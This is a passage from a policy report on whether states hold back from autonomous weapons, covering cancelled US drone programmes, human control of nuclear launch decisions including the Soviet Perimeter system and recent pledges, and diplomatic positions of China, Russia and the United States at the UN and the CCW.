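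It is less clear that fear also ended the programme, because the link to a human operator should have removed the objection, yet the Air Force let LOCAAS lapse by 2007. Watts, writing shortly before the end, concluded that the main barrier was a cultural reluctance to let software make attack decisions, and probably not the technology or the price. Robert Work, as the first section described, attributed the programme's end to the risk of hitting the wrong target, and acknowledged that a link added cost and new weaknesses. The link may also have made the weapon less appealing, because a commander who scatters dozens of cheap munitions over a battlefield may not have dozens of operators to watch them.

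There are also fewer independent accounts than there seem to be. Boulanin and Verbruggen name controversy over autonomy as a key reason for the American, British and German cancellations, along with cost and technical trouble, but they rely on Watts for the US Air Force case. Watts was less sure why the Army dropped its Loitering Attack Missile, a ground-launched version of LOCAAS. He suspected similar reasons, but the Army mentioned concerns about cost in its budget papers.

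Watts wondered whether China would share American inhibitions but had no evidence either way. The Air Force decided against LOCAAS because of how its commanders felt about software, and Chinese commanders may feel differently.

### J-UCAS and SWORDS

People also cite two cancelled or sidelined American robots as evidence of caution about autonomous weapons, though neither was clearly an autonomous weapon. The Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems (J-UCAS) programme produced the X-45A, a stealthy jet meant to jam radars and bomb air defences alongside crewed aircraft. The Pentagon scrapped the programme in 2006, while defence budgets were booming and thousands of drones were going to Iraq and Afghanistan, so a lack of money is an unlikely explanation. Scharre blames intense resistance in the armed forces to giving combat jobs to uncrewed aircraft, and he does not mention any fear that the X-45A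 would attack the wrong target.

The Navy carried on with an experimental drone called the X-47B, but it later chose to develop a tanker to refuel crewed jets instead of a combat drone, even though Chinese missiles could outrange its carrier fighters and members of Congress were pressing for a combat drone. The Navy therefore declined for years to build the obvious answer to a serious threat, whereas people who argue that a rival would build a weapon anyway often assume that armed forces respond to each other's weapons almost automatically. Chinese and Russian officers may also be attached to their existing weapons.

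The Air Force has since dropped its objection to combat aircraft without pilots, but not its objection to ones that choose their own targets. *Ready, Fire, Aim* (Brown et al., 2025) describes its plan to buy relatively cheap autonomous combat drones to fly alongside its fighters. Andrew Hunter, then the service's acquisition chief, said it had taken strong leadership to overcome the "cultural barriers", according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force admits more work needed on acceptance of AI-piloted aircraft*. But in DefenseScoop's *‘Live, live, die’*, Air Force generals said that a person would still have to consent before one of these drones released a weapon.

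SWORDS was a small tracked robot with a machine gun that a soldier aimed and fired by remote control. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007, but immediately ordered soldiers to keep them in fixed positions behind sandbags, partly because of "involuntary movements", according to the magazine article *Gun-toting robots*. Kevin Fahey, who ran the Army's ground combat programmes, said that the turret had moved without a command. The gun never fired by itself, but "everybody lost confidence in it", he told a robotics conference, as National Defense reported. The manufacturer disputed some of this, calling the story an urban legend in Gizmodo's *Combat Robots Not Being Withdrawn From Iraq* and saying the robots were still in Iraq.

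The Army sidelined SWORDS mainly because it feared error, but the error was a mechanical or control fault in a weapon with a person in the loop. Losing trust in a machine because its turret moves unexpectedly is not restraint as this report uses the word. The episode does show how easily soldiers lose trust in an armed robot. Chinese or Russian soldiers who had to stand beside such a machine would probably react in much the same way.

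### Weapons that stayed in service

Britain cancelled a loitering munition called BLADE but kept Brimstone, a missile that can pick out armoured vehicles by itself. Before launch, the operator sets an area for it to search and must judge whether civilians or friendly troops are inside. The missile then uses radar images to find armoured vehicles and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. Boulanin and Verbruggen considered the later Dual-Mode version the only guided munition in service in 2017 that could select its own targets. A soldier or aircraft can also guide that version with a laser, so a person can control it when the situation is too confused to trust the radar.

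Brimstone is therefore not a case of a state giving up an autonomous weapon. British officers could accept it partly because the operator has to know the area before firing. A missile that flies straight to a small area has far fewer chances to find the wrong vehicle than a munition that circles for half an hour.

CAPTOR was the American version of the torpedo mines mentioned in the first section. It could send its torpedo after a target up to 8,000 yards (7.3 kilometres) away. The US Navy kept it in service throughout the 1980s and 1990s and then retired it. Scharre says the only such weapon still in service is the Russian PMK-2, which Russia and China both use.

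Russia's decision to keep the PMK-2 after the United States retired CAPTOR is poor evidence about restraint. Scharre gives no reason for CAPTOR's retirement. It came after the end of the Cold War, so a shortage of targets is at least as likely an explanation as fear of error. Russia may have kept the PMK-2 simply because it worked.

### Cheap drones, data links and jamming

Scharre asked in CNAS's *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) why the Harpy was the only weapon in use that searched a wide area and attacked by itself, when the technology was decades old. Part of his later answer was McGrath's point that commanders do not want to waste a missile costing a million dollars or more on an area that may be empty.

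That reason is now much weaker. Scharre points out that a reusable drone can search an area, find nothing and return with its weapons unused. Expendable drones have become cheap enough that a commander can afford to lose some. Neither change makes a weapon better at recognising its target, so officers still have the other reason to hold back, which is the risk of hitting a passing merchant ship or a bus.

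When Scharre asked McGrath what he would most want in a future missile, McGrath chose a data link over autonomy. "You've got to talk to the missile," he said. The Navy has since moved in that direction. Operators can redirect newer Tomahawks by satellite, and a version for attacking moving ships has a new seeker. Scharre also describes a promotional video for the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can fly about 930 kilometres. In the video, a sailor chooses a particular enemy cruiser and fires. The missile loses contact in a jammed area, identifies the cruiser among the ships in the area where it could be, and attacks only that one.

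If the missile works as the video shows, it deals with TASM's main problem without choosing its own target. But Lockheed Martin's public descriptions are unreliable evidence of what it can do. After a critical article in The New York Times in November 2014, the company replaced "autonomous" with "semiautonomous" in several places, and later removed that word too. Scharre presumes that the missile itself did not change.

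Jamming makes the data link less reliable. A drone that loses its link can go home, attack the target a person already chose, or look for a new one. Going home is safe but lets an enemy defeat the drone with a jammer. The Ukrainian drones described in the first section continue to the chosen target if they lose their link in the last kilometre. Engineers can enable a drone to look for a new target by changing its software, and heavy jamming gives them a reason to do so.

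The danger depends on how well the weapon recognises targets. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the Norwegian company Kongsberg says its anti-ship missile, which compares a ship's heat image with a library of silhouettes, has almost no chance of attacking a civilian ship by mistake. Kongsberg has an interest in saying so, and a ship on open water is easier to recognise than a truck in a village. Still, better sensors could gradually remove the reason officers were reluctant to fire TASM.

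If the price of a missile made American officers reluctant to fire one into an empty stretch of sea, it probably discouraged Russian and Chinese officers too, and cheap drones have weakened that reason for all three countries. Few countries built autonomous loitering weapons before the 2010s, but that is weak evidence that Russia or China would hold back now.

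## Keeping the decision to launch nuclear weapons with people

As far as outsiders know, no nuclear power lets a machine order a nuclear launch. Cheap drones have weakened one reason for caution with conventional weapons, but lower prices don't make a mistaken nuclear launch easier to accept. At least four of the five long-established nuclear powers have publicly promised to keep the launch decision with people. The Soviet Union seems to have made the same choice in secret by the early 1980s, long before any of those promises.

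### Where a machine could enter the decision

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide how to respond and send the order. In the American system, satellites pick up the heat of a missile's engines soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile minutes later. Officers judge whether the warning is real, and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, describes the options to the president. A missile from Russia arrives in about half an hour, and one from a submarine near the coast arrives much sooner. Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that he would have had six minutes to decide. If the president orders a launch, the Pentagon sends a short coded message to the crews, who can fire land-based missiles within minutes.

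Software could take over part of any of these stages by interpreting sensor data, recommending a response, sending the order when certain conditions are met, or steering the weapon after launch. The US military already uses AI in the early stages. Daryl Kimball's speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the head of Strategic Command as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it to interpret "vast data streams". Kimball worries that faster planning could weaken human oversight of both the war plans and the final decision.

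Nobody has data from a real nuclear missile attack to train an AI warning system on, so a system that does well in simulations may not do well in a crisis. An enemy might also corrupt the training data to make the system ignore a threat. Officers under pressure may trust a machine's recommendation because it looks objective, according to *Global Governance of the AI Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from RSIS, a research school in Singapore.

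On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet satellite warning centre south of Moscow when its computers reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Relations with Washington were very bad, and three weeks earlier a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner. The warning had the system's highest confidence rating, but Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He had learned to expect a first strike with hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him, and he did not trust the new satellites. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for missile launches (David Hoffman, *The Dead Hand*, 2009).

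Petrov reported the warning as false mainly because it did not match how he expected the Americans to start a war, which the computers were not programmed to assess. A program set to launch on a high-confidence satellite warning would have done so, but one that waited for ground radars to confirm the attack would not have. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argues that Soviet leaders would have waited too. Petrov's job was to report, not to fire, and he later said he had been only about half sure. The episode is good evidence that a person can catch an error the designers did not foresee, though another officer might have passed the warning on as real. It is much weaker evidence that Petrov alone prevented a war.

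### What Washington, London and Paris have promised

In June 2022 the British government said in its defence AI strategy that it would keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it used AI. That July the United States, Britain and France promised in a joint paper for a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to maintain "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign ..." on the use of nuclear weapons. All three described this as long-standing policy. The American Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of nuclear policy, repeated the promise in October 2022 and applied it to decisions to start or end nuclear use.

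The word "informing" makes these promises broad, because it covers warning and advice as well as the order to launch. But "involvement" is a weak requirement, since an officer who reads an AI system's summary of the radar data and passes it on is involved even if he has no time to check it. Strategic Command's current use of AI is therefore probably consistent with the American promise. The promises are clearest about the order to launch, where governments have shown the least interest in using AI.

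They are also declared policy, which a later government could drop. In December 2024 Congress passed a statement that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision, but the statement was not a ban. According to Liang, the Senate's draft defence bill of June 2026 would prohibit the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Senator Ed Markey, two House Democrats and a House Republican had proposed a ban in 2023.

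The draft leaves out the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand tried to ban in a separate bill. This is a large gap. A president with six minutes to decide can do little more than pick from the options on the list, so a system that draws up the list has a lot of influence over the result. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to authorise a launch, and Senator Adam Schiff's would write into law an existing Pentagon rule against removing people from decisions on nuclear use, according to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*. Until one of these bills becomes law, the American commitment rests mainly on policy.

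### How Perimeter works

Soviet leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, and by the early 1980s several of them were old and ill. Engineers had been working since the 1970s on a system called Perimeter, later nicknamed the "dead hand", that would send a launch order to the surviving missiles even if nobody in Moscow was alive to give it. They tested it in November 1984, and it went on duty in early 1985.

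Most of what outsiders know comes from Valery Yarynich, a colonel who worked on the system. He described it in his book *C3* (2003) and in interviews with Hoffman and with the journalist Nicholas Thompson, who wrote about it for Wired in 2009. Their accounts agree on the main steps:

1. In a crisis, the military leadership activates the system, which also gives its crew permission in advance to act. In peacetime it stays largely dormant.
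2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as light, shaking of the ground, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. The system checks whether its links to the General Staff, the military's high command, still work. If they do, the leaders can give their own orders and Perimeter does nothing.
4. If there have been explosions and the links are dead, authority to launch passes to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
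5. The officers fire command missiles, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these fly over the country, they broadcast the launch order to the surviving nuclear forces.

Perimeter is therefore highly automated but has a person in the loop. The officers have little to judge, since their instructions are to check that the conditions have been met and then fire. But they can refuse, for reasons a computer would not consider. Yarynich told Hoffman that he would not have launched if he had been in the bunker, because half the world would already be gone and destroying the other half would make no sense.

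The United States had command missiles too, from the 1960s until 1991, but they needed an order from a living commander. For decades it also kept a general in the air around the clock who could take command if an attack destroyed the headquarters on the ground. Both countries were preparing for the death of their leaders, but the United States relied more on officers who could take over, while the Soviet Union relied more on a system that could detect by itself that nobody had taken command.

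Yarynich argued that Perimeter made a mistaken war less likely. A leader who received a doubtful warning, like the one in 1983, could switch the system on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow even if he died. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on the leader trusting the system and on the sensors working. It also concerns only the Soviet side. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, so the system could not have deterred the Americans. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, described it publicly in 1993.

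### The automatic version that Moscow turned down

Hoffman writes that Soviet planners also considered a version in which computers alone would order the launch, with no people in the bunker, and rejected it. If he is right, the Soviet Union chose not to build the kind of machine Americans feared it would.

The evidence is decent but not conclusive. Hoffman relied heavily on Yarynich, so their accounts are not independent. John Hines's interviews with former Soviet officials, conducted in the early 1990s for a Pentagon-sponsored study, are a better check. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist, told Hines that he had helped design a fully automatic system but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, a senior commander, had rejected it. Because Akhromeyev had turned down a system he had worked on, Surikov had less reason than Yarynich to make the Soviet military look responsible. But others Hines interviewed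 described the finished system as more automatic than Yarynich did. All of them spoke from memory about a system that is still secret.

The decision to keep duty officers in Perimeter fits the definition of restraint. The Soviet Union had the working sensors, communication checks and command missiles that Perimeter needed, so replacing the officers with a switch would have been a small technical step. The accounts suggest that senior officers did not want to give a machine the power to launch, though nobody has published the documents that would show their reasoning.

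There is no sign that American restraint played any part in the Soviet decision. The two governments had no agreement on the subject, and Soviet planners could not be sure what the Americans had built. They seem to have rejected the machine because it might have destroyed their own country by mistake. Of the possibilities set out in the first section, this looks like a rival that did not want the system. The case is evidence against the hope of influencing rivals by example, but also against the claim that Moscow builds whatever it can.

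It is harder to say whether Russia still keeps people in the bunker. In 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of its missile forces, confirmed that Perimeter was on duty, and in 2018 Viktor Yesin, a retired general, said that Russia had improved it. Neither statement shows how much of the work the crew now does, and outsiders cannot observe the procedure there.

### China's promise and its faster forces

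China refused for some time to make the same promise as the three Western powers. In September 2024, at a summit on military AI in Seoul, about 60 of the 100 countries present adopted a "blueprint for action" that called for human control and involvement in "all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. China did not sign, and Russia was not invited, according to GZERO Media's *What We're Watching*.

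Two months later, on 16 November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, according to the White House, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary made the same point, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. It was the first time China had said so, NPR reported in KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

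China accepted a narrower promise in Lima than the one it had rejected in Seoul. The Lima statement covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but not the actions that inform that decision or carry it out. It did not set up any checks or further talks, and official talks on nuclear arms had already stalled.

Still, Xi's promise is one of the few cases in which a rival's declared policy moved towards an American position after American pressure. The pressure may not have been the main cause. Biden was about to leave office, and Xi had reasons to want a calm handover to Donald Trump. Xi also gave up very little by making the promise. The political scientist Fiona Cunningham says Chinese leaders have long put tight central control of nuclear weapons ahead of the ability to use them quickly. A machine that could launch without the leadership's consent would threaten that control, so Xi may never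 have wanted one.

How fast China plans to launch is a tougher test. For decades it kept most of its warheads separate from its missiles and planned to retaliate only after it had been hit. This suited its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and left plenty of time to think. But a small force that waits to be hit may not survive. China has over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

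Chinese strategists have therefore debated a quicker response. The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, by China's Academy of Military Sciences, argued that China could launch after confirming that enemy missiles were on their way but before they exploded, without breaking its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. The Pentagon believes that China is now building the ability to do this. According to its 2025 report on the Chinese military, China has satellites that can detect a missile launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three or four minutes. The Pentagon has an interest in emphasising the threat, but Russia has said that it is helping China to build a warning system.

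Launching on warning would not violate the Lima statement as long as a person gave the order. But it would leave that person minutes to decide instead of hours or days, and make the software that interprets satellite data far more important. China's leaders would then face the problem Petrov faced, with less experience of false alarms than the Soviets or Americans had. It is hard to know how they plan to deal with it, because China has released little official information on its nuclear command system. EUNPD's *E-newsletter* (2026) reports that a survey by Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute found only limited Chinese disclosure, while the United States had published a great deal.

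### What Russia has said, and the votes at the United Nations

Russia's position is the vaguest of the five. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists it among the powers that have affirmed the principle of human control. Under Russia's published nuclear doctrine, most recently revised in November 2024, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, but the doctrine does not discuss AI. Russia does not seem to have made a promise as specific as the Lima statement.

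In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). Its preamble takes note of the American and Chinese statement and of the British and French policy, but mentions no Russian statement or policy. The Assembly demanded that states maintain human control and oversight over nuclear command and control systems, and urged nuclear powers that had not yet done so to publish policies barring these systems from starting a nuclear launch by themselves.

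The General Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). While the text was still in committee, Bjertén and Varella (2025) saw "grave danger" in the nuclear powers' opposition, writing in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners.

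The votes are weaker evidence than that. According to RSIS, the three Western powers objected that the text left out the possible benefits of AI in nuclear command, and Russia said that the nuclear powers should discuss the matter among themselves first. The resolution also asked for oversight of whole systems, including warning and communications, so a government could oppose it and still intend to keep the launch decision with people. India, for example, abstained but told the UN in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). The votes do show that the nuclear powers do not want other states to set the terms.

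Russia had another opportunity on 19 November 2026, when Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but gave no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said nobody would be forced to comply. Gulf News' *Trump, Xi, Putin reaffirm nuclear war's catastrophic stakes at Shenzhen summit* reports that the three leaders pledged closer cooperation on AI, and that Trump said he and Xi had agreed on the value of guardrails for it. Press accounts of the declaration mention no promise about AI in nuclear command.

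On 4 December, the 75 countries that have joined the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on the nuclear powers to ensure human control. All nine states with nuclear weapons had boycotted the conference, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026).

The public commitments of the five powers recognised by the NPT differ mainly in how much of the process they cover:

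| State | Main public commitment | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Joint promise and Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision |
| Britain | Defence AI strategy and joint promise, 2022 | The same, plus political control at all times |
| France | Joint promise, 2022 | Actions critical to informing and executing a decision |
| China | Statement with the United States, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
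| Russia | Nuclear doctrine, revised November 2024 | The president decides; nothing on AI |

No agreement lets any of these states check the others. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. While it was in force, its inspectors counted missiles and warheads but did not examine command software.

### Poseidon and the crewed bomber

A person can order a launch and then lose control of the weapon. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-armed torpedo the length of a large truck. Its small reactor would let it cross an ocean by itself. Russian television showed a diagram of it in 2015, apparently by accident, and Putin announced it in 2018. In October 2025 he said a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had run for a while.

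Russia's Poseidon torpedo reportedly has a range of about 10,000 kilometres and a top speed of perhaps 100 kilometres an hour. At that speed the full distance would take about four days, and it would probably travel more slowly to avoid detection. Radio signals barely penetrate deep water, so the crew that launched it might have no way to recall it if the war ended or the launch turned out to be a mistake. No one can recall a ballistic missile either, but it lands within about half an hour.

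By the American definition, Poseidon is probably a semi-autonomous weapon, like a cruise missile. It steers itself and is often described as autonomous, but as far as anyone knows, a person would choose its target, most likely a port or a coastal city.

Russia presents Poseidon as an answer to American missile defences, which a torpedo avoids altogether. In 2002, the United States left the treaty that limited those defences. Poseidon is good evidence that Russia will build strange and dangerous weapons if it doubts that its missiles would get through, but poor evidence about how Russia responds to restraint, because the American policy it answers expanded missile defences.

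The US Air Force has preferred to keep people on board its nuclear bombers. In 2016 General Robin Rand, who commanded them, told Congress that he liked having a pilot in the loop, particularly for nuclear missions. The Air Force left open the possibility of flying its new B-21 without a crew, but it is testing the plane with one. A bomber can turn back, and its crew may notice that something is wrong. An uncrewed bomber on patrol with a nuclear weapon on board might lose contact with its operators or be captured. The preference covers only part of the arsenal, since the United States also keeps hundreds of land-based nuclear missiles that nobody can call back after launch, and its bombers carry nuclear cruise missiles.

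Russia also still flies its nuclear bombers with crews. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green argued that states that fear losing their ability to retaliate are the most likely to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. Poseidon fits this argument well, and so does the lack of American interest in a similar weapon.

### Should the United States have its own dead hand?

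In August 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists on nuclear deterrence, argued in the online magazine War on the Rocks that "America needs a 'dead hand'". They thought hypersonic missiles and stealthy cruise missiles would leave the president too little time to respond. They proposed an AI system that "detects, decides, and directs strategic forces", following decisions the president had made beforehand, and cited Perimeter as a precedent.

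The system Lowther and McGiffin proposed would be more dangerous than Perimeter in one respect. Perimeter waits for nuclear explosions and the loss of contact with the leadership. Their system is meant to address the shortage of time before missiles arrive, so it would presumably have to act on warning alone, and a warning can be false, as the Soviet one was in 1983.

Within weeks, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, rejected the idea. He said there was no stronger supporter of military AI than he was, but that he made an exception for nuclear command. Asked whether the United States needed a dead hand, he said his immediate answer was no. Critics also pointed out that an AI system would have to learn from simulations, because no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war.

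The United States could retaliate hours or days after a nuclear attack, because some of its missile submarines are always at sea and no rival is known to be able to find them all. Warning times may shrink, as Lowther and McGiffin argue, but the president would still not have to decide within minutes unless he wanted to save the land-based missiles. An attack could kill everyone with authority to order a launch. The government can reduce that danger while keeping people in charge, by using airborne command posts, improving communications and setting clear rules on who takes over. An enemy could attack communications too, but a failure of these measures is less likely to start a war than a failure of an automated launch system.

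Lowther and McGiffin might reply that an enemy who doubts the president would have the nerve to retaliate would still believe that a machine would. This argument has some merit. Retaliation does nothing for the dead citizens of a destroyed country, so the threat is more believable if no person has to decide to carry it out, and some experiments suggest that people find automated nuclear threats more credible. But the machine deters only if the enemy knows about it and believes that it works, and advertising it would be frightening. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, Russia's former president, alluded to the dead hand in an online quarrel with Trump, who responded by announcing that he had moved two nuclear submarines.

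If the United States continued to hold back and Russia or China built a fully automatic system, the rival would gain some assurance that an attack on its leaders could not prevent retaliation. It would gain no new ability to destroy American submarines or stop American missiles, and a fault in the system could start a war that killed its own leaders. The United States would face that risk too, but building its own automatic system would not reduce it and would add a second machine that could fail. Fear of losing to a faster opponent is a reason to match a rival's drones, but it is a much weaker reason here because neither side's automatic retaliation system can defeat the other's.

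China might still have more use for a dead hand than the United States does. Its arsenal is smaller, and its leaders would have more reason to fear that they could not retaliate if American missiles became more accurate or American missile defences improved. They could respond with more automation, but so far they seem to be choosing more missiles, more submarines and faster warning. Their choice probably depends more on what the United States can do to Chinese forces than on whether it builds a dead hand.

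## What China, Russia and the United States have said and agreed

China gave up little when it promised to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, and the same may be true of most promises about conventional autonomous weapons. China, Russia and the United States have made statements on the subject for years, each with an audience in mind.

A rival can learn almost nothing from a statement that a government would also have made if it secretly planned to build the weapon. A rival can learn more from a promise that requires a sacrifice, such as scrapping a weapon that works or letting foreign inspectors into factories. None of the three countries has made a promise of that kind about autonomous weapons.

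A government's refusal to sign a text shows that it wants to stay free to decide, but not that it will build the weapon. It may plan to build it, but it may also distrust the other signatories, object to a single clause, or want to keep an option it will never use. The United States has never supported a ban on autonomous weapons, yet its Air Force let LOCAAS lapse when no treaty required it to.

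### China's offer of a ban on use

In April 2018 government experts met in Geneva for talks on autonomous weapons under the CCW. China said it wanted to negotiate a new protocol, an extra treaty attached to the convention, to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, noted that China had never said this before. The Chinese delegation stressed that the ban would cover only use.

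Under a ban only on use, China could still design, test and mass-produce the weapons and train soldiers to operate them, so in a war it could use them as soon as it gave the order. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military, noted in the online magazine Lawfare that the Chinese air force published details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms on the day of the announcement.

China also defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. Imagine a loitering munition that a crew launches towards a village where enemy soldiers are hiding. It has no radio link. For up to an hour it searches an area that the crew has set, using a trained image classifier to look for armed men, and it dives into the first one it recognises. If it finds nobody, a timer destroys it. Under the American rules this is an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval. China's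 position paper of April 2018 lists five characteristics:

| Characteristic in China's definition | Does the imagined drone have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy: people do not intervene or exercise control at any point in its task | Doubtful, because the crew chose the area and the kind of target |
| Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it once it has started | Doubtful, because the timer ends the search |
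| Indiscriminate effect: it kills and maims whatever the conditions and targets | No, because it looks for armed men, even if it sometimes mistakes a farmer for one |
| Evolution: it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, because its software does not change in flight |

The drone clearly lacks two of these characteristics, and China could argue that it lacks four. On a natural reading, the ban covers only weapons that have all five. Few commanders would want such a weapon, since they could not stop it and it might kill their own soldiers. The laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot tell soldiers from civilians. China was offering to give up a kind of weapon that no army is known to have or could lawfully use.

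In 2022 China used the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It also described "acceptable" ones, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time. The imagined drone fits neither class, because it lacks some of the five characteristics and its crew cannot suspend it. Armies that expect heavy jamming are likely to want weapons that fall between the two classes.

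The Geneva talks use a much wider description than China's 2018 definition. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft, describes an autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The imagined drone meets that description. The group, which includes China and Russia, accepted the wording provisionally, until the whole text was agreed. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners, many delegations wanted a broad description because they would decide separately which of the weapons it covered to prohibit. China's 2018 approach uses the definition itself to decide what to prohibit, so weapons outside it escape regulation as well as prohibition.

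The Chinese list may still reflect what worries Beijing. A weapon that nobody can stop and that changes unpredictably threatens the army that owns it. China's leaders closely guard their control of nuclear weapons, and may well dislike conventional weapons they cannot control. That gives some reason to think China would avoid such weapons, but little indication of whether it would build the imagined drone.

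### Russia's objections since 2017

Russia has opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons since the formal expert talks began in 2017, and its reasons have hardly changed. In a paper for the first session, it argued that no working examples of such weapons existed, so states did not understand them well enough to ban them. It also argued that the existing laws of war were sufficient and that restrictions could hold back civilian technology. In later papers, it described autonomous weapons as unmanned devices "other than ordnance" that carry out missions without an operator. That wording arguably excludes loitering munitions, which are themselves ordnance.

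Russia could claim that no working examples existed only by using a definition like this one, because Israel had been selling the Harpy for decades. If Ukrainian intelligence is right about the V2U, Russia has since used such a weapon itself. The argument about civilian technology is better, since software that recognises tanks differs little from software that recognises tractors. But a treaty could ban certain ways of using that software in weapons without banning the software itself.

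Russia has repeatedly used the CCW's consensus rule to impose its view. At the annual meeting in November 2018, several dozen states wanted to open negotiations, but Russia blocked them (Klare, *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban*, Arms Control Association). In November 2024, Russia refused to confirm the rules of procedure unless the meeting restricted observers such as campaign groups, so the states had to meet informally (Varella, *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, 2024).

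The treaty Russia blocked would have bound the United States too. A government that would build autonomous weapons only because its rival did should have some interest in a deal that limited both, so Russia's refusal is the best diplomatic evidence that it would build them even if the United States did not. But the United States also opposed a ban, so Russia could not have prevented American autonomous weapons just by agreeing to the treaty. Russia may also have doubted that anyone could verify American compliance.

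### The American case for voluntary guidelines

American diplomats have long argued that the laws of war already forbid the worst uses of autonomous weapons and that states mainly need guidance on applying those laws. In 2025 the United States joined Britain, Japan, Poland and seven other states in proposing draft articles with prohibitions based on existing law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

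In November 2026 the United States made a weaker proposal, that states spend five years drafting non-binding guidelines, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, relaying reporting by NPR, the American public radio network. The secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had recently warned in a speech against "quoting laws to men with swords". He was not talking about autonomous weapons in particular, but he stated the general worry behind the American position, that law restrains only the people who respect it.

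That worry is reasonable, since outsiders can seldom check what a weapon's software allows. But a government that would cheat on a treaty would also ignore guidelines. The practical advantage of guidelines is that the United States could abandon them as soon as a rival did, without breaking the law or formally withdrawing from a treaty. Five years is also a long time to spend on a non-binding text, and armies would keep buying drones in the meantime.

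The United States has moved from supporting to opposing UN General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons. In 2023 it voted for the Assembly's first such resolution, which asked the secretary-general for a report. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee called for work "with a view to future negotiation" by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). On 29 October 2026 the committee went further and called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". 163 states voted in favour and 9, including China, abstained. The United States voted against, along with Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026).

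These resolutions are not binding, so a yes vote also commits a state to little. The United States changed its vote after a change of government and as the resolutions became more demanding. It is hard to separate the effects of these two causes, and either could have changed the vote even if China and Russia had done nothing new.

### The summit in Spain

In February 2026, 85 countries met in A Coruña for the third summit on the responsible military use of AI. Only 35 of them signed its declaration, a non-binding list of principles that included human control over AI systems, a clear chain of command and careful risk assessment. The United States and China did not sign, according to BTW Media's *US and China Opt Out of Military AI Principles at Global Summit*.

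China and the United States both endorsed the vaguer statement of the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The United States also endorsed the Seoul statement in 2024, but China did not. Neither signed the Spanish text. BTW Media notes that this text was more concrete than its predecessors, which may have put off governments that were willing to sign general statements.

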